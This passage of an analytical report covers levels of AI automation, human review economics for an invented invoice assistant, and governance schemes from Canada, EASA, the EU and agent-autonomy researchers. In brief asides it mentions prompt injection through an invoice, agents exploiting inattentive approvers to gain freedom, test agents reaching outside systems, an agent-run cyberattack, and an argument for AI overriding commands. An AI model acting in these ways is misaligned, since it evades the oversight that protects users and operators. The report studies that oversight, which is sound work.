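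This proposal does better on workload and perhaps on over-reliance, but worse on awareness. Someone still has to decide which matters more and whether the company can accept 40 errors that nobody reviews.

### What each autonomy answer adds

The autonomy profile affects this choice because each answer points to a different precaution.

If the clerk can't trace the assistant's matches, the clerk's approval may offer less protection than level 2 suggests. The company should rely on the measured catch rate rather than on the clerk's approval. Slides hosted by NASA propose transparency to reduce the problems that highly automated systems cause when they fail. But in the vehicle experiments, a fuller display didn't help people reject more wrong recommendations, so the company should test any new display before using it as a reason to give the assistant more control.

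If the assistant's decisions vary, one successful trial is weak evidence. *The Checking Problem* recommends running the same input three times, which takes little effort. But three runs would usually miss an occasional change, so the company needs many more runs before it lets the assistant make large payments alone.

If the assistant learns, the company should repeat the fixed-set test on a schedule and require approval again whenever the assistant fails.

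An open assistant needs limits on what it can change, such as a payment queue that accepts only approved bank accounts. The company should set these limits before it removes any approvals.

### What review is worth

Suppose 1% of the invented company's 10,000 monthly invoices would lead to a wrong payment, and each wrong payment costs €400. Without review, the company would lose €40,000 a month. Reviewing an invoice costs €2.

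| Review | Errors caught | Loss prevented | Cost of review | Net saving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All invoices, clerks catch 70% of errors | 70 | €28,000 | €20,000 | €8,000 |
| All invoices, clerks catch 40% | 40 | €16,000 | €20,000 | −€4,000 |
| Riskiest 20%, clerks catch 70% | 42 | €16,800 | €4,000 | €12,800 |
| Riskiest 20%, clerks catch 40% | 24 | €9,600 | €4,000 | €5,600 |

Reviewing every invoice costs €20,000 and the errors would cost €40,000, so the review breaks even if clerks catch 50% of the errors. If the riskiest 20% of invoices contain 60% of the errors, reviewing only those breaks even if clerks catch about 17% of the errors in them. The other 8,000 invoices would then contain 40 errors, which would cost €16,000. Reviewing those invoices would cost the same amount, so even a clerk who caught every error would save nothing.

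Selective review saves the most money but lets more errors through. At a 70% catch rate, the company would make 58 wrong payments a month, compared with 30 if clerks reviewed everything.

Lonkar (2026), in *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition*, gives a general rule for when review pays:

q < 1 − r − c/L,

where q is the probability that an item is correct before review, r is the probability that it is wrong after review, c is the cost of review and L is the loss from an error. In the invented company, q is 0.99 and c/L is 0.005. If clerks catch 70% of errors, r is 0.003 and the right-hand side is 0.992, so review pays. If they catch 40%, r is 0.006 and the right-hand side falls to 0.989, so it doesn't.

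The rule treats review as fixed, but people can choose how long to check. *Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026) models a worker who weighs checking time against the time lost to missed errors. In one example, an error takes an average of five minutes to find, ten to repair and 600 to deal with if missed. Checking then saves time only if more than about 0.85% of drafts are wrong.

Above that threshold in Lijo's basic model, a better AI system makes the work faster but doesn't reduce the rate of missed errors, because the worker responds by checking less. The exact result depends on simplifying assumptions, but it suggests that wrong payments may fall by less than the assistant's own error rate.

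### Which assumptions to test

The catch rate is the first number to test, because the 40% estimate comes from only 50 planted errors. Reviewing everything would lose about €8,800 a month at the low end of the estimate's confidence interval and save about €1,600 a month at the high end. The auditor would need to plant about 195 errors to have an 80% chance of distinguishing a true rate of 40% from the break-even rate of 50%.

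The €2 cost matters just as much. In the planted-error test, clerks took a median of 4 seconds per payment. If the average were also 4 seconds and a clerk cost €40 an hour, each review would use about 4 cents of the clerk's time. Reviewing everything would save about €15,500 a month even at a 40% catch rate. The €2 figure might still be right if the company pays for the clerks' time whether or not they use it. The company should measure cost and catch rate for the same kind of review, because a careful check costs more than a glance and should catch more errors.

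The table leaves out correct payments that clerks block by mistake. If clerks wrongly held 50 payments a month and each delay cost €30, reviewing everything would break even at a catch rate of about 54% instead of 50%. *Human versus automation in responding to failures* (Sheridan and Parasuraman, 2000) gives a method for deciding whether a person or a machine should detect faults. It requires the rates of missed faults and false alarms for both, the costs and benefits of right and wrong decisions, and how common the faults are.

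Selective review depends on identifying the risky invoices. If the company picked 20% at random, those invoices would contain about 20 errors, and the net saving at a 70% catch rate would fall from €12,800 to €1,600. The auditor should therefore carefully check a random sample of the invoices that clerks don't review. About 5 in 1,000 of these will be wrong if the ranking works as assumed, and about 10 in 1,000 if it is no better than chance. Because these rates are close, the auditor may need several months of samples to tell them apart.

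*Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026), which simulated checks on US food-assistance payments, shows how much results can depend on reviewers' ability to correct errors. When only AI-flagged cases were reviewed, 17 jurisdictions reached the study's target if reviewers corrected 60% of the real errors flagged, and 21 did if reviewers corrected all of them. Adding ordinary review of some unflagged cases raised these numbers to 24 and 27. Flagged cases got no second review, so any error the first reviewer failed to correct remained.

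Another simulation, *Cost-Aware Post-Hoc Deferral Under Calibration and Shift* (2026), tested rules for sending an environmental AI system's uncertain cases to people. When missed cases had a low cost, review cost slightly more than full automation. When reviewers were right only 70% of the time, a rule that allowed for their mistakes sent them fewer cases (36.8% instead of 44.0%) and cut the total cost by about a fifth. A company that assumes its reviewers are perfect may send them too many cases.

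### Where the calculation fails

Averages can hide rare, very large losses. Suppose the invented company pays one forged invoice for €500,000 every three years. That averages about €13,900 a month, which is more than selective review is supposed to save. Yet two years of records might contain no such payment.

A record with no errors is also weak evidence of a low error rate unless it covers many cases. Lonkar calculates that it takes about 2,995 independent cases without an error to show, with 95% confidence, that the error rate is below 0.1%. At 10,000 invoices a month, a rate of 0.1% would still mean ten errors a month. Lonkar recommends a separate limit for each critical kind of error, such as a wrong amount or account, so that good results elsewhere can't make up for too many of these errors. The company could require approval for every change of bank details, regardless of how much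 review saves on average.

Errors can also happen together. If a large supplier changes its invoice layout, the assistant might misread 300 invoices in a day. The yearly average might hardly change, but the company could run short of cash before anyone noticed. Lonkar warns against treating invoices that share a supplier's template as independent, because this can make the results look much more certain than they are. A daily cap on automatic payments would limit the damage.

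The €400 covers only the company's own losses. An underpaid sole trader might miss a rent payment, which costs the company nothing. Leaving out such harms is more serious when a similar system decides who receives welfare benefits or medical treatment. An organisation could put a price on these harms, but the result would depend mostly on the price it chose, and the people harmed might never have agreed to that price.

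Some people may have a legal right to a human decision. An organisation can't ignore that right, even if human review costs more than it saves. A clerk's approval after a 4-second glance might not satisfy it.

### Different levels for different invoices

The invented company can choose different levels for different invoices. At an error rate of 1%, a perfect review of a €200 invoice prevents an average loss of at most €2, assuming an error can't cost more than the invoice. Reviewing smaller invoices therefore can't pay for itself unless they are wrong more often than average. For a €5,000 invoice where an error would lose the whole amount, even a clerk who catches only 40% of errors prevents an average loss of €20.

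| Invoice | Possible level of automation | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Under €200, known supplier and bank account | 4: the assistant pays, then informs | Review costs more than it is likely to save |
| €5,000, known supplier and bank account | 2: a clerk approves | Review is worth much more than it costs |
| Any amount, changed bank account | 2: a clerk approves after phoning the supplier on a number already on file | The whole payment could go to a thief, and the screen may not show anything wrong |
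| Disputed delivery | 1: the assistant lists options | Checking the decision takes nearly as much work as making it |

The choice of which invoices clerks review should depend on more than the probability of an error. *Risk Is Not Review Value* (2026) argues that priority should also depend on whether the reviewer can do anything about the error, how much harm it would cause and how much the review costs. In the paper's test, when reviewers could check 20% of answers, ranking by risk alone did nearly as well on one measure and worse on another. The difference depended partly on the test's assumptions about which errors reviewers could act on.

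The payment software should sort the invoices by amount, supplier and bank account, using records that the assistant can't change. If the assistant rated the risk, a sender could hide an instruction in an invoice telling the assistant to rate that invoice as safe.

The right amount of review can also change during the month. *Queue & AI* (2026) models reviewers who check an AI draft only if it looks risky enough. When work piles up, each minute of checking delays more tasks, so they check only the riskier drafts. Skipping more checks may be sensible for small invoices, but not for changed bank accounts, so the company should keep some reviews mandatory even when clerks are busy.

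### When to lower the level

The company should decide in advance which results would make it take back control. The clearest sign is a rise in errors among payments that nobody reviewed. If the auditor finds 15 errors in a random sample of 1,000 of these payments instead of the expected 5, the company should require approval for more invoices while it looks for the cause. It should do the same if the assistant fails the fixed-set test or becomes inconsistent on invoices it used to decide the same way each time. If the network log shows connections that nobody approved, the company should cut them off immediately and may need to stop the assistant altogether.

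The clerks might also show signs of this, such as taking much longer to match invoices by hand during an outage or no longer opening the notices that the assistant sends after payments. If approval times fall after the vendor announces a more accurate model, the company should repeat the planted-error test. In an experiment by Lijo, an AI reviewer checked 7 fewer of the 9 figures in each brief when it was told that the drafter's error rate was a tenth of the true rate. It let a wrong figure through in 22.5% of briefs, compared with none when it was given the true rate. The experiment shows that a reassuring accuracy figure can weaken review, though people may respond differently.

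A lower level of automation helps only if the people who regain control can use that control. Moving all payments from level 4 to level 2 would still let most errors through if clerks caught only 40% of them. The company might do better to narrow the assistant's access, restore an earlier version or give the clerks more time for each invoice.

Under Lijo's model, caution is the better choice when the evidence is unclear. In his example, a worker who thinks the AI makes a tenth as many errors as it does loses up to 33.5 minutes per task, counting later losses from missed errors. A worker who thinks it makes ten times too many loses only about 7 minutes, by checking too much. A company can therefore lower the level of automation on fairly weak evidence of trouble, but should have much stronger evidence before raising it. With the same figures, someone would have to audit 352 drafts without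 finding an error before it was safe to stop checking.

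## Rules that tie control to a level

The invented company chose its levels using its own estimates of errors and costs. Some governments and researchers have written general schemes, in which a level determines what a machine may do or what its owner has to prove. Canada's government scores how much harm a decision could do and limits the machine's role accordingly. Europe's aviation regulator bases the evidence it asks for on the machine's role. Most schemes for AI agents are only proposals, and several define a level by what the user still does.

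### Canada's impact score

The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* applies to federal departments that use a machine to make or help make administrative decisions. These are decisions that can affect someone's legal rights, privileges or interests, such as whether to grant a benefit or a permit. According to the Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, the rules apply even if an officer makes the final decision, as long as the system gives the officer a score, a summary or a recommendation. The rules don't cover a program that only does calculations or checks a clear legal criterion, such as a minimum age.

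The department scores its own project with a questionnaire, the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*. Its 65 risk questions add up to at most 169 points. Another 41 questions, about consultation and safeguards, add up to at most 77. If a project earns at least 80% of those 77 points, the department takes 15% off the risk score. The resulting score, as a percentage of the maximum, determines the impact level.

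| Impact level | Score | Who may make the final decision |
|---|---|---|
| I. Little or no impact | 0–25% | The machine, without direct human involvement |
| II. Moderate | 26–50% | The machine, without direct human involvement |
| III. High | 51–75% | A person |
| IV. Very high | 76–100% | A person |

In Simmler and Frischknecht's terms, impact levels I and II allow any level of automation, while impact levels III and IV allow only automation levels 1 and 2, where nothing happens until a person agrees. Other duties increase with the impact level. For example, outside experts must review the project from impact level II upwards, according to the Government of Canada's *Guide to Peer Review of Automated Decision Systems*.

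The Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results* gives a risk score of 30 and a mitigation score of 29 to a machine-learning tool that helps prioritise work on Employment Insurance, Canada's unemployment benefit. These scores are 18% and 38% of the current maximums. A project earns a deduction from its risk score only if its mitigation score reaches 80% of the maximum, so this one stays at 30, which puts the project at level I. Level II starts at about 44 points.

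At level I the department needs no peer review and has no extra duty to notify the public, but it kept people involved. Officers recalculate a claim if the client asks about it, and a separate branch reviews contentious issues that nobody has declared. The recalculation doesn't help clients who don't know there is anything to ask about.

The score depends mostly on what is at stake for people and what data the system uses, which together can add 107 points. Questions about the algorithm, including whether it can explain its outputs and whether it learns in use, can add at most 15, and a project with only those 15 points would score 9%. An opaque system that keeps learning therefore stays at level I unless its purpose or its data raises the score. The score is a sensible basis for choosing who makes the final decision, since a trivial decision is trivial however a machine reaches it, but a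 poor basis for choosing how often to retest the machine.

Departments have to review each assessment on a schedule and whenever the system's functions or scope change. Under the scope guide, retraining isn't a significant modification if it barely affects how the system works, but a department would need something like the fixed-set test to know how much effect it had.

The scoring rules can also push a level down. A department that doesn't know the answer to a question must choose the option with the lowest score, so a project can look safer because the department lacks information about it. Safeguards can lower the level too. A project with 90 risk points scores 53%, which is level III, so a person must make the final decision. If the project earns 62 of the 77 safeguard points, its score falls to 76.5 points, or 45%, and the machine may decide alone. Audit trails and a right of appeal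 protect people after a decision is made, but the officer they replace could have stopped it beforehand.

Departments complete the questionnaire when design begins and again before launch, and must publish the final results, which makes Canada's scheme unusually easy to inspect. The World Privacy Forum's *AI Governance on the Ground* reports that the criteria and scoring have changed over the years, and that the team in charge calls the tool a work in progress. But a published score describes what a department planned before launch, so it supports a stated level on the automation scale. Only records of use would show whether officers at level III ever overrule the machine.

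### Aviation levels and the evidence they demand

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) sorts AI systems by their relationship with the person using them, such as a pilot or an air traffic controller.

| EASA level | What the system does |
|---|---|
| 0. Non-decisional information automation | Gathers and analyses information, with no link to a decision |
| 1. Augmentation and assistance | Helps people gather information, analyse it or make decisions |
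| 2. Human–AI cooperation or collaboration | Decides or acts automatically under human oversight |
| 3. Advanced automation | Operates with limited or no human intervention in real time |

The agency also uses sublevels. Halldale's *Navigating the Runway*, an aviation trade article, describes level 1A as assistance to humans and level 1B as cognitive assistance in their decision-making. The division between 1A and 1B is close to the boundary where the lumberjack effect was strongest, which separates systems that only supply information from systems that help choose the action.

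EASA's level 2 is much broader. A system under human oversight might wait for a pilot's consent, allow a veto, or act and then report, which Simmler and Frischknecht count as three different levels. An airline that knows only that a system is at EASA level 2 can't tell what happens if the pilot does nothing.

EASA does not forbid any level of automation. Applicants describe their system and its level, and EASA adjusts what they must demonstrate to suit the application and its risks. Issue 02 of its concept paper on machine learning groups these demands under four headings: an analysis of trustworthiness, assurance of the learning process, human factors, and measures to reduce the remaining safety risk. The paper also includes worked cases, including an aircraft taxiing system that EASA studied with Boeing.

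Issue 02 covers only levels 1 and 2 and is not binding. EASA describes it as a first set of objectives rather than definitive guidance, but may still refer to it in an applicant's certification project. EASA reports in its AI Roadmap 2.0 that it already applies its first two concept papers to such projects through special conditions, which are extra requirements for a particular product.

Level 3 is still under consultation. EASA (2026) published a proposed Issue 03 that explores systems whose human user is remote or absent, and took comments until 12 August 2026. Binding rules are being developed separately. In November 2025 the agency opened a consultation on general specifications for trustworthy AI, and Bailey (2025), in *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation*, reported that a second proposal, due in 2026, would add them to the rules for each part of aviation.

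Canada's order of reasoning and Europe's suit different situations. A benefits office can always hand a file back to an officer, so it makes sense to ask first whether the stakes require one. A pilot often can't take over a calculation that a machine does a hundred times a second, so it is more useful to ask how good the evidence must be before anyone flies with the machine.

### The EU's duty of oversight without levels

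The EU AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk AI systems but does not set levels of automation. Under Article 14, the provider must design the system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. Those people must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret or disregard its output, stay aware that they may rely on it too much, and stop it. The oversight measures must suit the risks, the context and how independently of people the system operates. The organisation that uses the system must assign oversight to people with the training and authority to do it.

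So the provider and the user decide between them what oversight means in each case, and no score determines when a person must have the final say. There is little experience to learn from, because the duty was due to start in August 2026 but doesn't apply yet. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, July 2026) reports that an amending law moved the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 for the uses that the Act lists, such as recruitment and credit scoring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety laws, such as medical devices. Paying supplier invoices isn't on the list, so the invented company would be free to dismiss its clerk.

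European data-protection law has required human involvement for longer. *Humans in automated decision-making under the GDPR and AI Act* explains that the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires human involvement in automated decisions to be meaningful, and warns that human oversight can fail to protect people or even make things worse for them.

The European Data Protection Supervisor, which oversees how EU institutions handle personal data, considers oversight meaningful if active involvement improves the quality of decisions and isn't just a formality, and effective if it has a tangible, positive impact on outcomes (EDPS, 2025). The invented clerks would meet part of this standard. They catch about 40% of wrong payments, so they improve outcomes, but most of their approvals take 4 seconds. Neither definition specifies a catch rate, so a lawyer could argue either that the clerks'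 oversight qualifies or that it doesn't.

A checklist from EDPS (2026) adds that oversight should be proportionate to risk, with formal and fail-safe processes for high-risk processing and lighter ones elsewhere. It has no numbered levels, so it can adapt to cases that a questionnaire would misjudge. But two organisations with the same system may reach different answers, and nobody can check those answers by redoing the arithmetic, as they can with a Canadian score.

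### Feng's five roles for the user

Most official rules of this kind predate AI agents. In *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025) propose five levels designed for agents. They define autonomy as the extent to which a developer has designed an agent to operate without its user, so in this report's terms their scale mainly measures automation. Each level is named after the role left to the user. They illustrate the levels by giving one agent the same request at each level, to explain the economic impact of generative AI in the United States since 2022.

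| Level | User's role | How the agent handles the request |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | Operator | The user plans and does the research. The agent suggests search terms and summarises reports on request |
| L2 | Collaborator | Both plan and work in parallel. The user can edit the plan and take over the agent's work at any time |
| L3 | Consultant | The agent plans and does the work, and asks for advice on direction. The user can pause it and request changes but can't take over |
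| L4 | Approver | The agent contacts the user only when it is stuck, needs a password or is about to do something consequential |
| L5 | Observer | The agent does everything. The user can read a log and switch it off |

The agent has the same model, tools and computer in every row. This is the basis for Feng and colleagues' central claim that autonomy is a design decision separate from an agent's capability. A developer can make a very capable agent ask before each step, or let a weak one run unattended if its task is simple enough. They also separate autonomy from agency, by which they mean the capacity to act intentionally. A program that can only use a calculator but runs all day unsupervised has low agency and high autonomy, while an agent with many tools that keeps asking for feedback has high agency and low autonomy.

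A company can require human approval for every invoice a model pays, however capable the model is. Firms that describe growing autonomy as an effect of better models are therefore describing their own choices. Capability still limits how much autonomy is practical. If a developer removes the approval step from an agent that gets half its payments wrong, nobody can use the agent.

The role names also don't show how much a user does. Feng and colleagues ask how to keep users at L4 from approving requests without considering them, and whether an agent with its own goals could exploit a bored user to gain more freedom. Users may not know which role they have. Lassiter and Bent cite a 2026 study by Shome and colleagues in which some participants misunderstood when they needed to take over from an agent and hesitated to give it instructions because they couldn't tell how far it would go.

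### Certificates for agents

Feng and colleagues propose an autonomy certificate to turn the levels into permissions. This digital document would state the highest level at which an agent may operate, given its model, instructions, tools and surroundings. A third party would issue it, perhaps a public body such as the UK AI Security Institute, a non-profit such as the testing organisation METR, or a company.

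The developer would submit a working copy of the agent and an "autonomy case", meaning arguments and evidence that the agent behaves at a given level and no higher. The third party would run its own private tests and issue the certificate if the results supported the case. A new tool or setting could invalidate the certificate, because it might change when the agent consults its user. The developer would then have to apply again, though a minor change might get a quicker review.

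Other agents, as well as people, could read the certificate. A developer who wants to combine several agents could use their certificates to spot problems before connecting them. If all the agents are at L1, each will wait for someone to give it work. If all are at L5, they may hardly communicate, and the developer will struggle to steer them or find faults.

Rules that tie control to a level might also correct a weakness in AI companies' safety policies, some of which treat it as a danger sign if a model can complete a task such as earning money by itself. An agent that needs a single click of approval would not meet that criterion, though Feng and colleagues point out that it carries similar risks to one that needs no approval.

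In the proposed test for assigning a level, the tester first runs the agent on a set of tasks with no help. If the agent reaches a chosen success rate, it counts as L5. If it doesn't, the tester allows approvals, then advice, then closer collaboration, until the agent passes. This finds the least help the agent needs, which depends heavily on how capable it is. But a certificate is supposed to limit how much freedom the agent will take, which is a design decision.

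For example, suppose the threshold is 95% and the invented assistant proposes the right payment for 99% of test invoices. If the tester scores its proposals, the assistant reaches L5 even though it can't make a payment without a clerk. Other agents would move up a level after an upgrade to a better model, while treating their users the same way as before. A test suited to the certificate would give the agent a reason to act without asking and count how often it did.

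The certificates are still a proposal, and they would cover only the agent's behavior. An agent could ask for approval every time, as certified, while the clerk approved 30 of 50 planted errors.

### The TrustX risk tiers

*TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (Liu, Saxena and Asthana, July 2026) uses Feng's levels as one part of a risk score for agents that an organisation builds itself. Someone in the organisation picks the agent's level, from L1 to L5, then rates the agent from 1 (low) to 3 (high) on twelve dimensions. These include how much human supervision it has, what it can change, how many systems it reaches, whether anyone can undo its actions and how sensitive its data are.

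A high-risk result calls for rigorous controls such as outside validation, continuous monitoring and perhaps board approval. A medium-risk result calls for measures such as a kill switch, and a low-risk result calls for documentation and basic supervision.

Liu and colleagues classify an agent as high risk if any dimension scores 3 or if it is at L5, so that many harmless properties can't average out one dangerous one. They also calculate an average, which they say helps to separate medium from low risk, but under their own rules it never does. An agent must score 1 on every dimension to be low risk, so a single 2 is enough for medium, and the average can't reach their threshold of 1.5 unless some score is above 1. The tier therefore depends only on the highest score on any dimension, unless the autonomy level raises it.

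Few agents are likely to score 1 on all twelve dimensions. Liu and colleagues apply the framework to seven typical kinds of agent and rate four as high risk, three as medium and none as low. Even a tool that only suggests the next line of code is rated medium risk, because it retains session memory and has access to confidential files. A program that advises a person, who then makes the decision, is rated high risk because it may read regulated data.

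An agent's rating can also depend on who scores it. The typical transaction agent makes purchases and payments, but it gets only 1 for what it can do, the score for a system that reads or advises. The rubric gives 3 for "full transaction execution authority". The lower score keeps the agent at medium, and a stricter scorer would put it at high. The scores are illustrations rather than results for real systems, and Liu and colleagues list subjective scoring among the framework's main limitations.

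They expect critics to call the framework too strict, and answer that early warnings help developers build protections that let a product last. That is plausible for a single product, but a company with 40 agents, 30 of them high risk, can't use the tier to decide which to look at first.

### Who may start a task

The software-engineering model by Hasan and colleagues, from September 2026, defines its levels by what authority an agent has rather than by what its user does. At AL0, the agent is a passive tool. An AL1 agent only makes suggestions, and an AL2 agent carries out tasks someone gives it. An AL3 agent may also divide a task into parts and start new tasks within its assigned work. Only an AL4 agent may change who is on the team, how the work flows or which rules apply.

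The worked example is a tool in which several AI agents help a person write and rank software requirements. During writing, the product owner agent produces the document and is at AL2. The developer and tester agents only comment, so they are at AL1. During ranking, these two agents rise to AL2 because they produce their own rankings, which count towards the result.

In this scheme, whoever designs the working method assigns the levels and can attach constraints, such as requiring human approval before new software goes live. The model is still conceptual, but Hasan and colleagues plan case studies and, later, a version that adjusts authority during the work.

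Applied to the invented invoice assistant, the schemes disagree about what a large change in control amounts to:

| Scheme | A clerk approves every payment | The assistant pays, then informs the clerk |
|---|---|---|
| Simmler and Frischknecht's automation scale | 2 of 5 | 4 of 5 |
| Feng and colleagues | L4 | L5, if the clerk can only switch it off |
| Hasan and colleagues | AL2 | AL2 |
| Liu and colleagues | High risk | High risk |

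With the clerk in place, the assistant is near the bottom of the automation scale but near the top of Feng's. It behaves like an L4 agent because it asks for approval of payments, which are consequential actions, and does everything else without consulting anyone. It would still be at L4 if it paid invoices under €200 without asking, although that would remove 7,000 approvals a month.

Hasan's level stays the same because the assistant carries out the same assigned task either way. The risk tier stays the same because the assistant's long-term memory alone scores 3. A manager who relied on either of these could remove the last human check without the rating changing. Hasan's level would change, though, if the assistant began to open disputes with suppliers on its own initiative, while the level on the automation scale would not if a clerk still approved each payment.

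### How much involvement workers want

In all of these schemes, developers, managers or officials make the choice. For *Future of Work with AI Agents* (2025), Shao, Zope and colleagues at Stanford University instead surveyed 1,500 American workers in 104 occupations about 844 of their tasks. They also had AI experts judge what agents could do with the same tasks.

Workers favoured automating 46.1% of the tasks, mostly to free time for work they valued more. They also rated how much human involvement they wanted, from H1, where the AI does the task alone, to H5, where it can't work without a person's continuous involvement. Higher numbers mean more human involvement, the reverse of Feng's scale. H3, an equal partnership, was the most common preference in 47 of the 104 occupations. On 47.5% of tasks, workers wanted more human involvement than the experts thought technically necessary.

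That gap may exist because workers know of difficulties that outsiders overlook, or because they want to protect their jobs or keep the parts they enjoy. The experts judged the technology of early 2025, and today they would probably say that fewer tasks need people. Workers' wishes may not have shifted as much, so the gap may well have widened.

The survey is better evidence of what people will accept than of what is safe. A clerk might happily give up the dull work of checking invoices, and the company would lose whatever protection the checks gave. The survey also left out the suppliers who depend on those payments. Still, an employer who picks L4 for people who want L2 should expect some of them to work around the system, making the actual level different from the stated one.

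### Whether anyone should build fully autonomous agents

Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues argue in *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (2025) that agents at the highest level of autonomy should not be built. They rank agents by how much of a program's flow the AI model controls. At the lowest level, the model's output has no effect on what the program does next. At higher levels, the model chooses between branches, picks tools and decides whether to continue. At the highest level, a fully autonomous agent writes and runs new code, beyond limits that people set in advance.

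Mitchell and colleagues compare the benefits and risks at each level for values such as accuracy, privacy and safety. They conclude that risks to people grow as users give up control, and that safety risks matter most because people can die. They favour agents that leave people some control. As a historical example, they cite a false alarm in 1980, when American warning computers reported that more than 2,000 Soviet missiles were on their way. Staff found the mistake by comparing different warning systems.

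The comparison supports caution at each step up, but a ban on the top level needs a further reason. Driving also gets riskier with speed, and the case for a speed limit depends on where the harm starts to outweigh the benefit. The top level differs from the others because nobody remains who can notice an error and stop it. This is a strong reason for a ban where errors are irreversible, as with missiles, but a weak one for an agent that sorts photographs.

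Feng and colleagues agree that the risks of L5 may outweigh the benefits in most cases, but allow two exceptions. One is work so complex that a person's interventions would make the result worse. There is some evidence that this happens: on tasks where AI alone outperformed people alone, people working with AI did worse than the AI alone. But this evidence concerns average accuracy and is of little use for judging the risk of rare disasters.

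The other exception is an agent in a closed environment, such as a simulation, where its actions can't affect the outside world. This exception looked safer before the 2026 incidents in which agents under test reached outside systems. A developer who relies on it now has to show that the environment is closed.

In *Artificial Intelligent Disobedience*, Mirsky (2025) argues that most AI teammates are too obedient. This is nearly the opposite of Mitchell and colleagues' position, though she is not replying to them directly. A guide dog is more useful because it refuses to cross when a car is coming, even if its owner commands it to, and Mirsky wants machines that can do the same. Such a machine would need to know its standing goals, work out what the person wants and how they plan to get it, and check that plan against those goals. It would then need to propose an alternative, ask a question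 or, if necessary, override the command.

Much of this is compatible with human control. The invented assistant could be allowed to refuse a payment that a clerk has approved if the bank account changed that morning, but not to send one. A wrong refusal would delay the payment until the clerk corrected it. The conflict with Mitchell and colleagues begins higher on Mirsky's scale, where disobedience means breaking the constraints. In her example, a warehouse robot breaks through its fence to carry explosives away from a fire. That would be welcome in a real fire, but the owner has to trust the robot to recognise one, and the fence was there in case it couldn't.

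Part of the dispute is over what "fully autonomous" means. A coding agent that writes and runs programs comes close to what Mitchell and colleagues call fully autonomous, but Feng and colleagues would place it at L4 or lower if its user approves the important steps. A ban would therefore cover quite different products depending on which definition the law used.

A ban on the top level would also fail to prevent some serious harms. Liu and colleagues cite Anthropic's November 2025 disclosure that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used Claude Code to attack roughly 30 targets. The agent carried out 80 to 90% of the attack by itself. People directed the rest, so the agent wasn't fully autonomous by most definitions.

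### The dimensions each scheme ignores

All of these schemes deal with automation in some way. They are much less thorough about the four dimensions of technical autonomy.

| Scheme | What it asks about | What it ignores |
|---|---|---|
| Canada's questionnaire | Transparency and adaptability; openness in part, through questions about data | Determinism |
| EASA's levels | None of the four | All four, although the guidance that goes with the levels covers explainability |
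| The EU's oversight duty | Transparency, since overseers must be able to interpret the output | Determinism, adaptability and openness |
| Feng and colleagues | Openness in part, since a certificate depends on the agent's tools and surroundings | Transparency, determinism and adaptability |
| Liu and colleagues | Adaptability and openness in part, through memory and reach into other systems | Transparency and determinism |
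| Hasan and colleagues | Openness in part, through the power to bring in other agents | Transparency, determinism and adaptability |

Rules that only partly account for an agent's autonomy can mislead. In the TrustX rubric, an agent that works inside a single internal system gets the lowest score for reach, even if that system is a mailbox that any stranger can write to. The framework includes a question about whether an agent changes its behaviour in response to feedback, but the answer doesn't affect the tier. Feng's certificates lapse when a developer adds a tool, but the proposal has no rule for an assistant that rewrites its own notes every night, which may change its behaviour just as much.

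None of the six covers whether the same input gets the same output. Inconsistency in payments is mainly a matter of cost, but in public benefits it is also a matter of fairness. If two people with identical circumstances apply on the same day and a machine accepts one and refuses the other, the refused applicant has a grievance even if both answers were defensible. A Canadian department could test for this before launch by running a sample of old applications 50 times each and publish the result beside its impact score.
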